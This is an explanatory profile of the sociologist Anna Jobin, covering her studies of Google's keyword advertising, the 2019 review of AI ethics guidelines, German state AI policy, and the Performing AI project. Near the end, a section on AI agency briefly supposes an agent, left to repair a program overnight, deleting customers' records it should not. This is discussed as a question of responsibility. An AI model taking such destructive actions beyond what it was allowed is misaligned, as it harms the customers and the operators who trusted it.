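# Anna Jobin: career and public views, from the sociology of algorithms to Swiss media policy

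## Who is Anna Jobin, and what did the early research on Google show?

Anna Jobin is a Swiss social scientist who studies how people, companies and governments deal with algorithms and artificial intelligence. She is an assistant professor at the University of Fribourg and the first author of a much-cited 2019 study of AI ethics guidelines, in which governments, companies and other bodies state principles for the acceptable use of AI. From 2021 to 2026 she headed the Federal Media Commission, the independent expert body that advises the Swiss government on media. Her earlier research dealt mostly with Google, especially its search advertising, in which advertisers bid on users' search terms to place ads beside the results.

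The dates below come from Jobin's 2026 CV, except for the end date of her commission presidency, which comes from the University of Fribourg's page *Anna Jobin*.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Licentiate, University of Fribourg |
| 2011–2016 | Independent consultant (Sociostrategy), Lausanne |
| 2016–2018 | Visiting researcher, Cornell University and Tufts University, United States |
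| 2018–2020 | Senior researcher, ETH Zurich |
| 2019 | Doctorate in social sciences, University of Lausanne |
| 2021–2024 | Senior researcher, Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, Berlin |
| 2021–2026 | President, Federal Media Commission |
| 2023–2025 | Senior researcher and lecturer, University of Fribourg |
| Since July 2025 | Assistant professor, University of Fribourg |

Jobin's main subject for her licentiate, the older Swiss counterpart of a master's degree, was sociology, and she also studied economics and information management. She then ran Sociostrategy, a one-person business that advised clients on social media and online communication and offered workshops on digital change. This work brought her close to the online marketing trade some years before she began interviewing people in it.

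Jobin's academic work on Google started at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne. Avis d'expert‧e‧s (2013), a directory of academics run by Swiss broadcasters and universities, already listed Jobin there in February 2013. EPFL's entry *Jobin, Anna* lists an affiliation with its digital humanities laboratory, the DHLAB.

### What a sociologist asks about an algorithm

Much of this research belongs to science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make and use science and technology, and how these shape society in turn. A computer scientist studying a search engine will ask how quickly it answers, whether the most relevant pages come first, and how to stop spammers from gaming the ranking. Those questions presuppose a definition of "relevant". A sociologist of algorithms asks who chose that definition, whose work keeps the system going, who pays to be seen, and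 what people believe happens when they type in a search.

The researcher then has to study the technical parts together with the people, rules and organisations around them, as one sociotechnical object. Jobin and Bilat (2015), in *Les services numériques grand public et leurs utilisateurs*, presented three approaches of this kind to consumer digital services. Most writing about Google uses the word "user" only for people who search. Under a sociotechnical approach, Jobin counts advertisers as users too, because they work with Google's system all day and their habits help sustain it.

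### How a word gets a price

Frédéric Kaplan, Jobin's co-author at EPFL, called the business these advertisers take part in "linguistic capitalism". In *Linguistic Capitalism and Algorithmic Mediation* (2014), he argued that Google had built the first global market in words, and he described the auction behind it. In a hypothetical example, two hotels both want an advert beside searches for "Schweiz", German for Switzerland.

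1. Each hotel chooses the word and names the most it will pay for a click. Google helps with an estimate, which for "Schweiz" stood at 0.66 Swiss francs in September 2013. Say hotel A offers 0.80 francs and hotel B offers 0.60.
2. Google gives each advert a quality score from 1 to 10. The score depends on how well the text fits the word, how often people click on the advert and how good the linked website is, among other things, and Google keeps the exact formula secret. Say A gets 4 and B gets 8.
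3. Google multiplies offer by score and sorts the results. A comes to 3.2 and B to 4.8, so B's advert goes on top although B offered less.

Under the usual rule for such auctions, the winner, B, pays less than its offer. It pays just enough to hold its place, which here is 3.2 divided by 8, or 0.40 francs, and only if somebody clicks. Google runs a new auction for each search, which in 2012 meant about three billion a day.

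In a small case study, *‘I Am not a Web Search Result! I Am a Free Word’*, Jobin and Glassey (2014) looked up Switzerland's name in several languages on Google's Swiss site and in its planning tool for advertisers. The tool's highest suggested price was 0.66 francs for the German "Schweiz", followed by 0.41 for "Switzerland", 0.35 for the French "Suisse" and 0.20 for the Italian "Svizzera". The Romansh "Svizra" had no suggested price. A search for "Svizzera" on the Italian-language version of the site returned news from media in Italy and none from Switzerland, whereas the German and French versions showed Swiss news. The planning tool also sorted related phrases oddly, putting "apartments Switzerland" under sights rather than real estate.

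All of this comes from searches for a single word, made from Lausanne within two and a half hours on 11 September 2013. They show that Google treated five names for the same country differently, but not why. For example, German speakers are the largest language group in Switzerland, and more advertisers competing for them would produce the same order of prices. Jobin and Glassey grant that Google probably follows what people searching in each language tend to want, but they object that Google did not tell those people it was doing so. The settings beside the results described them as coming from the whole "web", when the language of the interface had already changed what appeared. This point doesn't need a large sample, because readers can check it against the screenshots.

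### Does Google steer people towards words that sell?

A year earlier, Jobin and Kaplan (2013) had tried to answer a harder question with a more technical method. In *Are Google’s linguistic prosthesis biased towards commercially more interesting expressions*, they asked whether Google's autocompletions and spelling corrections lean towards words that earn the company money. A misspelled word attracts few bids from advertisers, and its corrected form may attract many. "Linguistic prosthesis" is their term for any function that comes between what people mean to write and what they end up writing.

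Jobin and Kaplan proposed to model two functions. The first, A(x), takes the string x a person has typed so far and returns the set of completions that Google suggests. The second, V(s), returns the suggested bid for a string s. If the completions in A(x) regularly had a higher V than one would expect, that would be a sign of bias. Nobody can test every string every day, so they planned to let a program pick the queries. It would favour regions of language where its predictions were improving fastest and skip those where nothing was changing. Every day for a year, a script would collect the completions for the chosen queries and look up the suggested bid for each one.

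They presented the design at a digital humanities conference in Nebraska while the experiment was still under way. They reported no answer to the question in their title, and they warned that the study could not settle whether Google's market in words was changing natural language. A positive correlation would have been hard to interpret, because popular phrases make good completions and also draw many advertisers. Completions and high prices would therefore go together even if Google's engineers had never looked at a price. In 2014, Kaplan wrote that autocompletion "may not be explicitly biased" towards valuable expressions. By then, Kaplan was making the weaker claim that completion pushes people towards more regular phrases, which are easier to sell.

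Google's suggestions depend on what millions of people have typed before. Jobin discussed this in a 2015 paper for the Swiss Sociological Association, titled in French "Algorithm makers in spite of themselves: the contributors to Google Search and 'digital labor'". Digital labor is the idea that people's everyday clicks and queries online are work that earns money for a platform. Jobin and Glassey had already described how Google's algorithms "learn" from use whether a given result suits a given word. On this view, people who search are helping to build the product, mostly without knowing it. Whether this counts as "labor" depends more on definition than on evidence, since searchers get something back and few would say they were working.

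### The people who buy the words

Jobin's doctoral thesis at Lausanne, *Interacting with Google AdWords*, turned to users who certainly are at work: the specialists who place search adverts for clients through AdWords, the platform that Google has since renamed Google Ads. The fullest account of interviews from those years is a later journal article, Jobin's *Valuating Words* (2023). (The CV has it down for 2021, but the journal published it on 29 August 2023, in volume 9, issue 3.)

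Jobin began in 2015 by reading the trade press and going to local industry events. By 2018 she had written to 16 Swiss professionals who held Google's certification and ran campaigns themselves. The nine who agreed to talk were all men and worked at six agencies. Six of the men worked in the French-speaking part of the country and three in the German-speaking part. The interviews lasted between 45 minutes and two hours. Jobin recorded and transcribed them, then coded the transcripts twice, first to let themes emerge and then to group the ones that overlapped. Three other people in the industry supplied background.

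The puzzle in the article is that Google's system sells strings of letters. If someone types "yoga" and an advertiser has bid on "yoga", Google treats the two as the same, whatever each meant by the word. The professionals therefore have to account for meaning themselves. One of them said that people in France mostly search for "auto" insurance while French-speaking Swiss search for "voiture" insurance, so he writes separate adverts for each. He said he did this to save money rather than out of courtesy to the customer, since a closer match raises the quality score, and a higher score lowers the cost of a click.

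Some factors outside Google affect a word's value. Swiss law restricts the advertising of medical products, so one professional bids on "wellness" to be safe, and the word becomes more expensive as more advertisers do the same. Words are also cheaper when the client's existing website already ranks well for them. Google imposes limits of its own, too. One man could not use the name of his client, an international sports association, until the association asked Google to unblock it.

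Jobin sorts the professionals' own work on words into four "semantic practices":

- **Attaching meaning.** One interviewee likes "discount" and "sale" because they bring clicks. Another, who advertises luxury goods, excludes the same words as "parasitic".
- **Ascribing intention.** They ask themselves what a person who needed the client's service would type.
- **Algorithmic association.** They take up related words that Google's planning tool suggests, including some they would never have guessed.
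- **Measuring relevance.** They read clicks, costs and sales off the reports.

Once a campaign is running, the last of these crowds out the others. One interviewee said his agency had learned "to not value our own opinion too much" after the launch.

Jobin concludes from this that words have no fixed market value, that pricing them takes a great deal of work, and that Google stays central because it supplies nearly all the figures advertisers use to judge what they buy from it. The last point seems to me the article's most important one about the market, because in older media outside organisations certify the audience numbers.

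Jobin also finds that the system favours large budgets. A campaign improves by trial and error, so a new firm has to pay for failed adverts before it has the data to place effective ones. This contradicts Google's claim that search advertising is a level playing field. High prices can also hurt the public. Jobin cites a British case, described by the researcher Pip Thornton, in which the political attack slogan "the dementia tax" drove up advertising costs for dementia charities.

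Nine interviews can establish that these practices exist and how the people who follow them explain them, but not how common each practice is or how much a small advertiser loses. Jobin defends the number by citing research in which interview studies stopped yielding new themes after 9 to 17 conversations. That research supports the list of practices better than it supports the claim about small firms. The people who made that claim sell their services to advertisers, so they benefit from the view that an amateur with little money will waste it. They may well be right, but it would take spending records to show it. The interviews are also old for the industry, and advertising platforms have since automated more of the targeting that these men did by hand.

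### What is "organic" about a search result?

Search professionals call the unpaid links on a results page "organic". During her American research stay, Jobin wrote a short essay about the word with Malte Ziewitz, who taught in Cornell's STS department. *Organic search* (Jobin and Ziewitz, 2018), published on the Humboldt Institute's blog, examines how the farming metaphor serves the people who use it.

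They argue that the word "organic" helps Google separate unpaid results from what is for sale. Google's founders had written in 1998 that they wanted a search engine free of advertisers' preferences. By calling some links organic and others paid, the company can sell the top of the page and still maintain that nobody can buy a place in the ranking. For website owners, the word makes a moral distinction between ways of becoming more visible. Buying adverts is the approved route, and Google supports it with dashboards, data and help forums. Those who try to rise in the unpaid results get only generic guidelines and have to work out which changes Google will accept and which it will treat as manipulation.

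Searchers rarely see the word. Jobin and Ziewitz cite a Hamburg study in which only 1.3 percent of participants correctly distinguished adverts from unpaid results on five screenshots. They suggest that the label could strengthen people's belief that results are natural and simply given. This is the weakest step in the essay, because a word that searchers rarely see can have little direct effect on their beliefs. The confusion measured in the Hamburg study could just as easily come from Google's page design.

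### Why algorithms are not neutral

Jobin also made the general argument to a wider public in German. A book chapter, dated 2016 in the CV, has a title that mentions apple pie and customs control and ends "why algorithms are not neutral". In May 2018 Jobin published an article on the subject, *Was herauskommt, weiss niemand so genau* ("Nobody knows exactly what comes out"), in the Zurich daily *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. It opens by describing a disagreement between people who hold algorithms responsible for much of daily life and people who reply that algorithms have always existed and that the word is a fashionable name for neutral computer technology. Jobin finds both positions understandable but insufficient, and refers to Melvin Kranzberg, the historian of technology known for the maxim that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral.

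Jobin and Glassey argued in 2014 that Google avoids having to account for its own choices by presenting itself as a mirror of its users. Their argument answers the second camp's reasonable point that Google's system applies the same rules to everyone, and that lopsided results may only reflect what people search for. In their example, Google's Swiss site opened in German by default, so an Italian speaker in Lugano who refused cookies got the German version, which gave different results. Even if nobody at Google wished Italian speakers ill, someone had to pick a default, and any default would have suited some people better than others.

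In that sense, the early research supports the claim well. A few good cases are enough, because one consequential choice inside a system shows that the system isn't neutral. It would take more to support the stronger claim that Google skews language or search results towards whatever earns it the most. That would need the kind of measurement that Jobin and Kaplan designed in 2013, with some way to separate a word's price from its popularity.

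## What did Jobin do at ETH Zurich, and what did the study of AI ethics guidelines find?

From 2018 to 2020 Jobin was a senior researcher in the Health Ethics and Policy Lab at ETH Zurich, Switzerland's other federal technical university. Effy Vayena, a professor of bioethics at ETH, leads the lab. Its researchers study the ethical and legal questions that new technology raises in medicine and health research, for example when a hospital wants to train a diagnostic system on patient records.

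Jobin's post at ETH Zurich was in ethics and governance, and her years of sociological research on Google's adverts were relevant to it. Much of the work was empirical and involved finding out what the people and organisations with a stake in AI thought ethical AI required. She had just coded her interviews with advertising specialists by theme, and at ETH she did something similar with documents in which companies and governments explained what they meant by "fair" or "transparent". She also wrote about medicine. Human-IST, her later institute at Fribourg, lists a 2020 paper she wrote with Felix Gille and Marcello Ienca on what people mean by trust in healthcare AI.

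Another subject from the lab was citizen science, in which members of the public collect or analyse research data, usually unpaid. With James Scheibner and Vayena, Jobin wrote a handbook chapter, published in 2022, on volunteers who use internet-connected devices. HIIG's *Anna Jobin, Dr*, a profile page at the Humboldt Institute in Berlin, lists the chapter and a talk Jobin gave on the same problem in January 2021. Hospital researchers normally need an ethics committee's approval and each participant's consent. A volunteer with a fitness tracker or a home sensor may record relatives and neighbours without their consent, and the manufacturer may keep a copy of the data. The chapter's title pairs these devices with the "right to science", the human right to take part in scientific progress and share in its benefits. Rules strict enough to protect relatives and neighbours can conflict with that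 right by excluding volunteers from research.

### How the team found and sorted 84 documents

By 2019 many organisations had published principles for AI. Jobin said in an interview reported by Naratek that the guidelines had "sprung up like mushrooms". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint released that June, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) asked whether these organisations were moving towards a global agreement. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, on 2 September 2019.

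Such guidelines are soft law, meaning they guide conduct without being legally binding. No scholarly database indexes them, so the team had to search for them in stages.

| Where the team looked | Documents added |
|---|---|
| Four web pages that already collected such guidelines | 27 |
| The first 30 Google results for each of six phrases, and articles found there | 13 |
| Google results 31 to 200 for the same phrases | 15 |
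| References in the documents already found | 17 |
| New publications up to 23 April 2019 | 12 |
| Total | 84 |

The search phrases included "AI principles" and "ethical AI". Because Google personalises its results, the researchers logged out of their accounts, deleted their cookies and searched in private mode. These precautions were sensible but incomplete, because the interface language also changes the results, as Jobin's earlier work had shown. All six phrases were in English, which also limited the search.

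To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, deal with AI or a near equivalent such as algorithms, and express a moral preference for some course of action. The team left out laws, technical standards, academic articles, and anything not written in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, the languages they spoke. For some long reports, they included only the relevant part, such as the section of a House of Lords report that proposes an AI code.

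One researcher then went through all 84 documents and attached a short label, or code, to every relevant passage. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 turned out to concern ethical principles. Two researchers sorted these into 13 categories and merged two of them into others, which left 11 principles. If a company promised "explainability", a regulator wanted "disclosure" and a professional association asked for "interpretability", the team counted all three under transparency. The five most common principles were these:

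| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Some of the wordings grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, diversity, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

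Beneficence, or doing good, came next, in 41 documents, followed by freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6). No principle appeared in all 84 documents.

The ranking depends partly on how terms were grouped. "Justice and fairness" covers about 16 wordings, while "dignity" covers only the word itself, and a narrower definition of justice would have lowered its count. Grouping doesn't fully explain the ranking, though, since privacy has two wordings and still ranks above freedom and autonomy, which has seven. The 84 documents also aren't all independent, because they include three successive reports from the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre, and two versions of the same text from the engineers' association IEEE.

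Companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18, and 88% of the total dated from after 2016. The United States accounted for 21 and the United Kingdom for 13. (The preprint has 20 and 14 because it places one American foundation in Britain.) Another 19 came from the European Union, including 13 from individual member states, and four came from Japan. Canada, Iceland, Norway, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, South Korea and Australia had one each. African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. Neither China nor Switzerland had a document of its own in the collection. In the published article, the team concluded that richer countries were shaping the debate and that this revealed an imbalance of power.

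### The same words with different meanings

The study is best known for finding five shared principles. Jobin and colleagues gave equal weight to their finding that organisations naming the same principle disagree about what it means, why it matters, whom or what it concerns and how to apply it.

Suppose a bank uses AI to turn down loan applications. Under one guideline, a transparent bank tells applicants that it used AI. Under others, it publishes the source code, discloses what it does with their data, or explains the decision in non-technical terms. Most issuers that gave a reason for transparency wanted to reduce harm and improve the system, while some cited legal requirements or customers' trust, and a few connected transparency with democracy. To achieve it, data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies proposed most of the technical solutions.

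Issuers disagreed over who bears responsibility, variously naming developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. The British software company Sage wanted AI held accountable in much the way people are, while others insisted that only humans can be responsible. Deutsche Telekom stressed AI's benefits for customers, and the Montréal Declaration, drawn up at the city's university, extended them to "all sentient creatures". IBM considered trust indispensable if AI was to fulfil its potential, but CERNA, a French commission on research ethics, warned against trusting AI too much.

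Principles can also conflict. Removing bias from a system often requires larger and more varied data sets, but people who want control over their personal data may not want to supply them. A hospital faces this conflict when it seeks more records from minority patients so that its diagnostic tool works equally well for them. A guideline that endorses both fairness and privacy doesn't help the hospital unless it also ranks the two.

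The finding about disagreement seems more secure than the one about convergence because it is based on passages that readers can look up and compare, and it doesn't change if someone redraws the categories. It also limits what the convergence can mean, because if "fairness" covers both statistical bias in a data set and a citizen's right to appeal, 68 mentions of it are weak evidence that the issuers would agree on an actual case.

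### Did the search miss much of the world?

Jobin and her colleagues read five European languages, so their search was likely to find mostly Western documents. They acknowledged that a language bias may have tilted their collection towards English, but said they had tested their search procedure in advance, kept it broad and followed up references until no new documents appeared. These steps made the search thorough within those languages, but it would still miss a guideline available only in Chinese or Portuguese.

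*Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, reviewed 200 documents in six languages, including Chinese, Spanish and Portuguese. Most still came from Western Europe and North America, so the imbalance in the 2019 study was not due only to its authors' languages. It may still have been partly due to where people look. Corrêa and colleagues started from two existing collections, and they report that one of them, kept by the organisation AlgorithmWatch, held 167 documents, none from Latin America.

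Two smaller reviews found privacy mentioned more often than the 2019 study did. It appears in 56% of Jobin's 84 documents, 77% of the roughly 20 prominent guidelines Thilo Hagendorff selected, and 97% of the 36 documents sampled by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues. The reviews coded documents differently, but the gap is probably partly because prominent and comprehensive documents cover more topics, so a reviewer who picks those will see more agreement. As in the 2019 study, Fjeld's team also found disagreement over meaning. The documents they counted as covering privacy included a 2018 Chinese white paper that accepted the use of AI to obtain data beyond what people had consented to, and an Indian strategy paper that wanted citizens made aware enough to give real consent.

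The 2019 figures therefore cover only documents collected by April of that year. By October, a report that Jobin co-wrote put the number of such documents above 90. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* covered 112 documents from 25 countries, produced between 2016 and mid-2019, and emphasised how much the three kinds of issuer differ. Jobin and colleagues had seen signs of these differences. For example, companies wrote less about discrimination than about fairness or bias, and public bodies wrote more about jobs.

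### Do principles change anything?

How often organisations mention fairness does not show whether they behave fairly. Jobin and her co-authors never claimed it did, and they named putting principles into practice as the necessary next step. Their one claim about conduct, in the published version, was that in certain fields soft law can influence decisions about as much as legislation does. The work they cite for this is about medicine, where licensing bodies and courts can hold a doctor to professional guidelines. A software company that breaks its own AI principles usually faces nothing comparable, so the analogy is weaker than their sentence suggests. Later in the paper they write more cautiously that it remains to be seen whether such norms will influence individual practitioners.

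*An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines*, a 2022 study of 70 documents, made the related criticism that researchers had counted the guidelines but seldom analysed their content systematically. This is a little unfair to Jobin and colleagues, who devoted most of their results to differences in meaning, though they had to cover 11 principles in a few pages and gave most of them only a paragraph or two.

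Mittelstadt (2019) soon raised the objection about enforcement in the same journal, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. Starting from the figure of 84 initiatives, he reported the criticism that many of them, especially those sponsored by industry, were virtue-signalling meant to delay regulation. He found this "difficult to dismiss" because the initiatives had mostly produced vague principles.

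Jobin and colleagues had raised the same suspicion in their introduction, noting that companies stood accused of using ethics to avoid regulation or to recast social problems as technical ones. They also observed that it was unclear who should enforce ethical oversight, and they wanted to see how guidelines would fit with binding law. Their study supplies much of the evidence for Mittelstadt's point about vagueness, but it can't show that anyone wrote a guideline to delay a law, because a document's text rarely reveals that. Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020) examined motives separately in *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance*, proposing a typology of the obvious and less obvious reasons for issuing such documents.

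Policymakers were meanwhile turning to law. SwissCore's *The challenge to regulate AI in an ethical way* presented the ETH study and a European Parliament briefing to readers in Brussels as the incoming Commission president was announcing legislation on AI. Ienca and Vayena later wrote *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020), without Jobin, for the Council of Europe committee that was examining whether to draw up a legal framework for AI.

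### What does "inclusive" mean?

Jobin and four co-authors examined a single principle, inclusion, in more detail in *Towards an Inclusive Future in AI* (Belinchon de la Banda, Bollmann and colleagues, 2019). The report describes a project by the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus, the swissnex network of Swiss science offices abroad and the initiative AI Commons. The organisers held 11 workshops in eight countries in the spring of 2019, and about 120 participants produced 43 proposals for making AI more inclusive.

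The authors began with the guidelines and found, as the ETH study had, that they used the same terms to mean different things. IBM used inclusiveness to mean algorithms without bias, Microsoft to mean accessible design, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, to mean economic growth that benefits everyone. The authors concluded that the apparent global agreement might be "rather superficial". They also called inclusiveness one of the few universally acknowledged principles, but they reached that conclusion by counting fairness, equity, diversity and several other terms as closely related. The ETH team had placed inclusion under justice and fairness, and even that broader category was absent from 16 of the 84 documents.

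The participants' proposals fell into six groups:

- AI systems without bias against particular groups
- open access to data and algorithms
- users' rights and transparency
- economic growth that reduces inequality
- equal access to education
- a say for more people in how institutions govern AI

Some of the proposals conflict. One participant wanted a marketplace in which people control and sell their own data, while others wanted a global repository that pools public and private data for everyone. The ETH study had described this tension between control over data and the need for more of it a few months earlier. The report carries a disclaimer that the proposals do not necessarily reflect its authors' opinions, so one can't credit Jobin with either idea. In the introductory chapter, the authors give their own view that voluntary commitments "will hardly suffice to ensure an ethical future"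 and that binding rules will first require clearer definitions.

The project aimed to include more of the world, and its workshops took place in Europe, India, South Korea, Brazil and the United States. None was in Africa, a gap that Jobin and colleagues had also found in the guidelines.

### From principles to processes

In 2020 Jobin wrote two pieces on her own about putting AI ethics principles into practice. *Ethics Guidelines Galore for AI – so Now What?* appeared on ETH's blog in January. *Ethische Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), whose subtitle means "from principles to processes", is a longer chapter in *Digitaler Wandel und Ethik*, a volume that the geneticist Markus Hengstschläger edited with Austria's advisory council on research and technology. Jobin opens the chapter by remarking that artificial intelligence is out and ethical AI is in. Her references include Mittelstadt's article,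 a paper by Jess Whittlestone and colleagues on tensions between principles, and several studies of systems already affecting people's lives.

A principle states an aim, such as fairness, while a process settles who checks a system against that aim, at what stage, on what evidence and with what power to stop it. Jobin cites a study by Doris Allhutter and colleagues of an algorithm that Austria's public employment service meant to use to sort job seekers by their predicted chances of finding work. Almost everyone would agree that the sorting should be fair, but they could still disagree about whether those with the poorest prospects should get more help or less. A process can at least establish who makes that choice and how a job seeker can contest it.

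Processes have the same enforcement problem, however. A company can ignore the result of an ethics review, just as it can ignore a principle it has published, unless somebody outside the company has the authority to object.

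## What has Jobin studied in Berlin and Fribourg since 2021?

In February 2021 Jobin joined the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, where she was a senior researcher until January 2024. At ETH she had mostly studied principles written by organisations with no power to enforce them. In Berlin she studied governments, which can enforce rules, and how AI became a subject that governments and newspapers felt they had to address.

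Her post was part of an international project, Shaping 21st Century AI, whose researchers compared Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Canada over the period 2012 to 2021. HIIG describes this as the decade of AI's "deep learning revolution", when systems that learn from large amounts of data overtook older methods at tasks such as recognising images. The project's subtitle includes the phrase "controversies and closure in media, policy, and research". In STS, a controversy reaches closure when people stop arguing about what a technology is for or who should control it, and take one answer for granted, whether or not it is the best. The researchers studied how this happened with AI in the press, in government and among scientists.

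Jobin's 2026 CV describes the job as research and coordination, and HIIG adds that she helped lead the consortium. Her closest collaborator was Christian Katzenbach, who worked at both HIIG and the University of Bremen. She returned to the subject in 2025, when she co-edited a special issue of the journal *Big Data & Society* on how AI becomes controversial.

### AI as an institution

Jobin and Katzenbach (2023) state the approach most clearly in *The Becoming of AI*, a handbook chapter in which they call AI a "sociotechnical institution". An institution in this sense is a settled arrangement that people count on and plan around, such as money. Banknotes have value because people accept them, and laws, banks and cash machines sustain that acceptance. AI has likewise acquired national strategies, research budgets and degree courses, and people plan around it even when they disagree about which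 systems count as AI.

Jobin and Katzenbach argue that AI's development depended on economics, politics and public discussion as much as on technical improvement. They trace this through research, media coverage and regulation, which can reinforce one another. For example, a laboratory's success at recognising images might lead to excited newspaper articles, which help persuade a minister to announce an AI strategy. The strategy might then pay for more laboratories and lead some statisticians to call their work AI so that they can get funding.

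Jobin and Katzenbach want researchers to start studying a system while people are still deciding what to build and what to call it. Researchers often start later, by measuring the bias or effects of a finished system.

"Just as much" is hard to defend, because nobody can measure how much each factor contributed, and a 13-page chapter on three large areas could hardly provide a way to do so. The history of AI also counts against a strong version of the claim. Companies and governments promoted AI heavily in the 1980s, but much of the funding disappeared when the systems disappointed. Deep learning lasted partly because it worked better. It is much easier to accept the weaker claim that money and politics affected which kinds of AI people built and how fast.

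### AI policy in the German states

Most studies of AI policy look at national governments and international bodies. *AI Federalism*, a working paper (Jobin, Güttel et al., 2021), pointed out that governments below the national level were also publishing documents on AI, and that analysts had largely ignored them. The journal version is *Subnational AI policy* (Liebig, Güttel et al., 2022), with Jobin as third author.

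Their case is Germany, whose 16 states share responsibility for research and economic policy with the national government. The national government can promise new professorships in AI, for example, but the states run the universities. Liebig and colleagues collected 34 policy documents from the states and analysed their themes qualitatively. They found that the states concentrated on four things:

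- passing knowledge from researchers to companies
- turning AI into commercial products
- fitting AI to each state's economic identity
- adopting ethical principles

The third theme is the one readers of national strategies would be most likely to miss. A state with many car factories has reason to present AI as the future of manufacturing, while a farming state has more reason to emphasize its use in growing crops.

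Liebig and Jobin wrote on HIIG's blog that every German state had issued at least one document on AI policy. This is good evidence that national strategies leave out part of a country's AI policy, but it is less clear how much. A state document may mostly repeat the national strategy, and states can announce programmes without funding them, so budgets would be a better test of which states were shaping AI. The study also covers only about two documents per state, too few to show much about any one state. Its argument applies best to other federations, such as Switzerland or Canada, because a centralised country would have less regional policy to study.

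### The master's programme in Fribourg

Jobin started at the University of Fribourg's Human-IST Institute in February 2023, a year before her Berlin post ended. The institute, directed by computer scientist Denis Lalanne, studies how people interact with computers. Jobin was a senior researcher and lecturer there until she became an assistant professor in July 2025.

Part of the job was to build and coordinate a new master's programme in Digital Society, and she also designed and taught compulsory courses for it. The anthropologist David Bozzini is its academic head, and Jobin advises the students. The main version is worth 90 credits, or a year and a half of full-time study, and a third of the credits are for the thesis and its defence. Teaching is in English. All students take a social history of computing and an introduction to computer science.

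Jobin (2026) tells prospective students in the slides *M. A. Digital Society* that one reason to enrol is that the "digital" is "too important to leave it to computer science". The slides contrast two views. Technological determinists think technology changes society from outside, and might ask what smartphones have done to teenagers. Others think society makes technology what it is, and would ask who decided that a phone should have an endless feed of videos. Jobin then quotes the sociologists Wiebe Bijker and John Law, who held that technology is never purely technical, nor society purely social. Students therefore have to ask both questions, and Jobin and Katzenbach asked much the same of researchers.

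In 2025 the Human-IST Institute also announced a seminar on AI ethics that draws on sociology, STS and philosophy, and a one-day course on generative AI that Jobin organised with the computer scientist Philippe Cudré-Mauroux.

### "Performing AI"

Jobin's largest current project is Performing AI, which runs from March 2025 to February 2029 with 3.6 million francs from the Swiss National Science Foundation. She is one of four principal investigators, along with Christopher Salter at the Zurich University of the Arts, Takashi Ikegami at the University of Tokyo, and Olivier Glassey at Lausanne, who co-wrote the 2014 study of Google with her.

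"Performing" here comes from the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin noticed that people can use some sentences to do things as well as describe them. A registrar who pronounces a couple married changes their legal status by saying so. The project extends this idea to AI. If ministers keep describing AI as a race between countries, officials may begin to fund it like one, which would make the description more accurate.

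According to Zurich University of the Arts' *SNF-project*, the researchers will look for this in policymaking, in scientific and artistic laboratories, and in everyday settings such as a museum. In the laboratories they study robots, artificial life and digital art, where people have to respond to machines in real time. Jobin's team in Fribourg studies policymaking by analysing the language of policy documents and mapping who is making which policies, much as she did with the German states.

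In the Human-IST Institute's *Interdisciplinary research project 'Performing AI' investigates artificial intelligence as a cultural phenomenon* (2024), Jobin said that AI is a broad term that people define differently, and that the Performing AI team does not see it as "an isolated technical phenomenon".

The first paper from the whole consortium came out in 2026, with Philippe Sormani as first author and Jobin fourth of six. According to the Human-IST Institute's *New peer-reviewed publication investigates Artificial Intelligence as an interdisciplinary phenomenon* (2026), the paper describes the project's methods and reflects on what it calls "wild interdisciplinarity". Its questions include how governments enact AI in their policies and what artists' work does to AI. The project has its remaining years to address these questions, so it is too early to judge whether the idea of performance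 explains AI policy better than ordinary document analysis would.

### Does AI ever act on its own?

According to the project's summary on Jobin's University of Fribourg page, AI is never "agentic on its own". The project is a joint one, and the phrase comes from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist known for studying how people use machines. The view may look out of date, because AI agents now carry out long pieces of work, especially in software, without anyone approving each step.

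Both views can be correct about the same agent. If a company leaves an agent to repair a program overnight, the agent acts on its own in the everyday sense, because nobody chooses its steps or watches it take them. It doesn't act on its own in Suchman's sense, because somebody wrote the task, gave the agent access to the files and decided what would count as a repair, and other people trained the model and keep its servers running.

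But this also means that nothing an agent achieves could count against the claim. An agent that worked unsupervised for a year would still depend on the people who built it. A surgeon also depends on nurses, instruments and a hospital, and people still say that the surgeon operated. The company therefore can't use the claim to work out how long it may safely leave the agent alone, or how likely the agent is to delete something it shouldn't.

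I think it is more useful after something has gone wrong. If the agent deletes customers' records, saying "the AI did it" leaves out whoever gave it permission to delete them. There would be a conflict only if someone concluded that AI can't do harm that no person chose. The project's summary doesn't conclude that, and it wouldn't follow, since the people who set up an agent may neither foresee nor control what it does next.

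### What experts recommend against misinformation

Jobin also co-wrote an expert survey on conspiracy theories and misinformation with Daniela Mahl of the University of Zurich, the first author, and four others. It was published in the journal *Communications* in 2026. The first three authors analysed the answers, and Jobin and the other two commented on the results until the whole team agreed.

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of each other's answers and then answer again. The team invited 120 people in 2022, and 47 from 13 countries completed the first round. Of these, 38 were scholars and nine were practitioners such as journalists and fact-checkers. In the second round, 26 of the 47 rated the importance of various measures from 1 to 4. Nine experts on Germany, Austria and Switzerland then met for a two-day workshop.

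| Area for action | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Regulation of platforms | 3.50 |
| Journalism and news media | 3.50 |
| Underlying social problems | 3.38 |
| Platforms' own moderation | 3.19 |
| Media literacy and advance warnings | 3.15 |
| Fact-checking | 3.04 |

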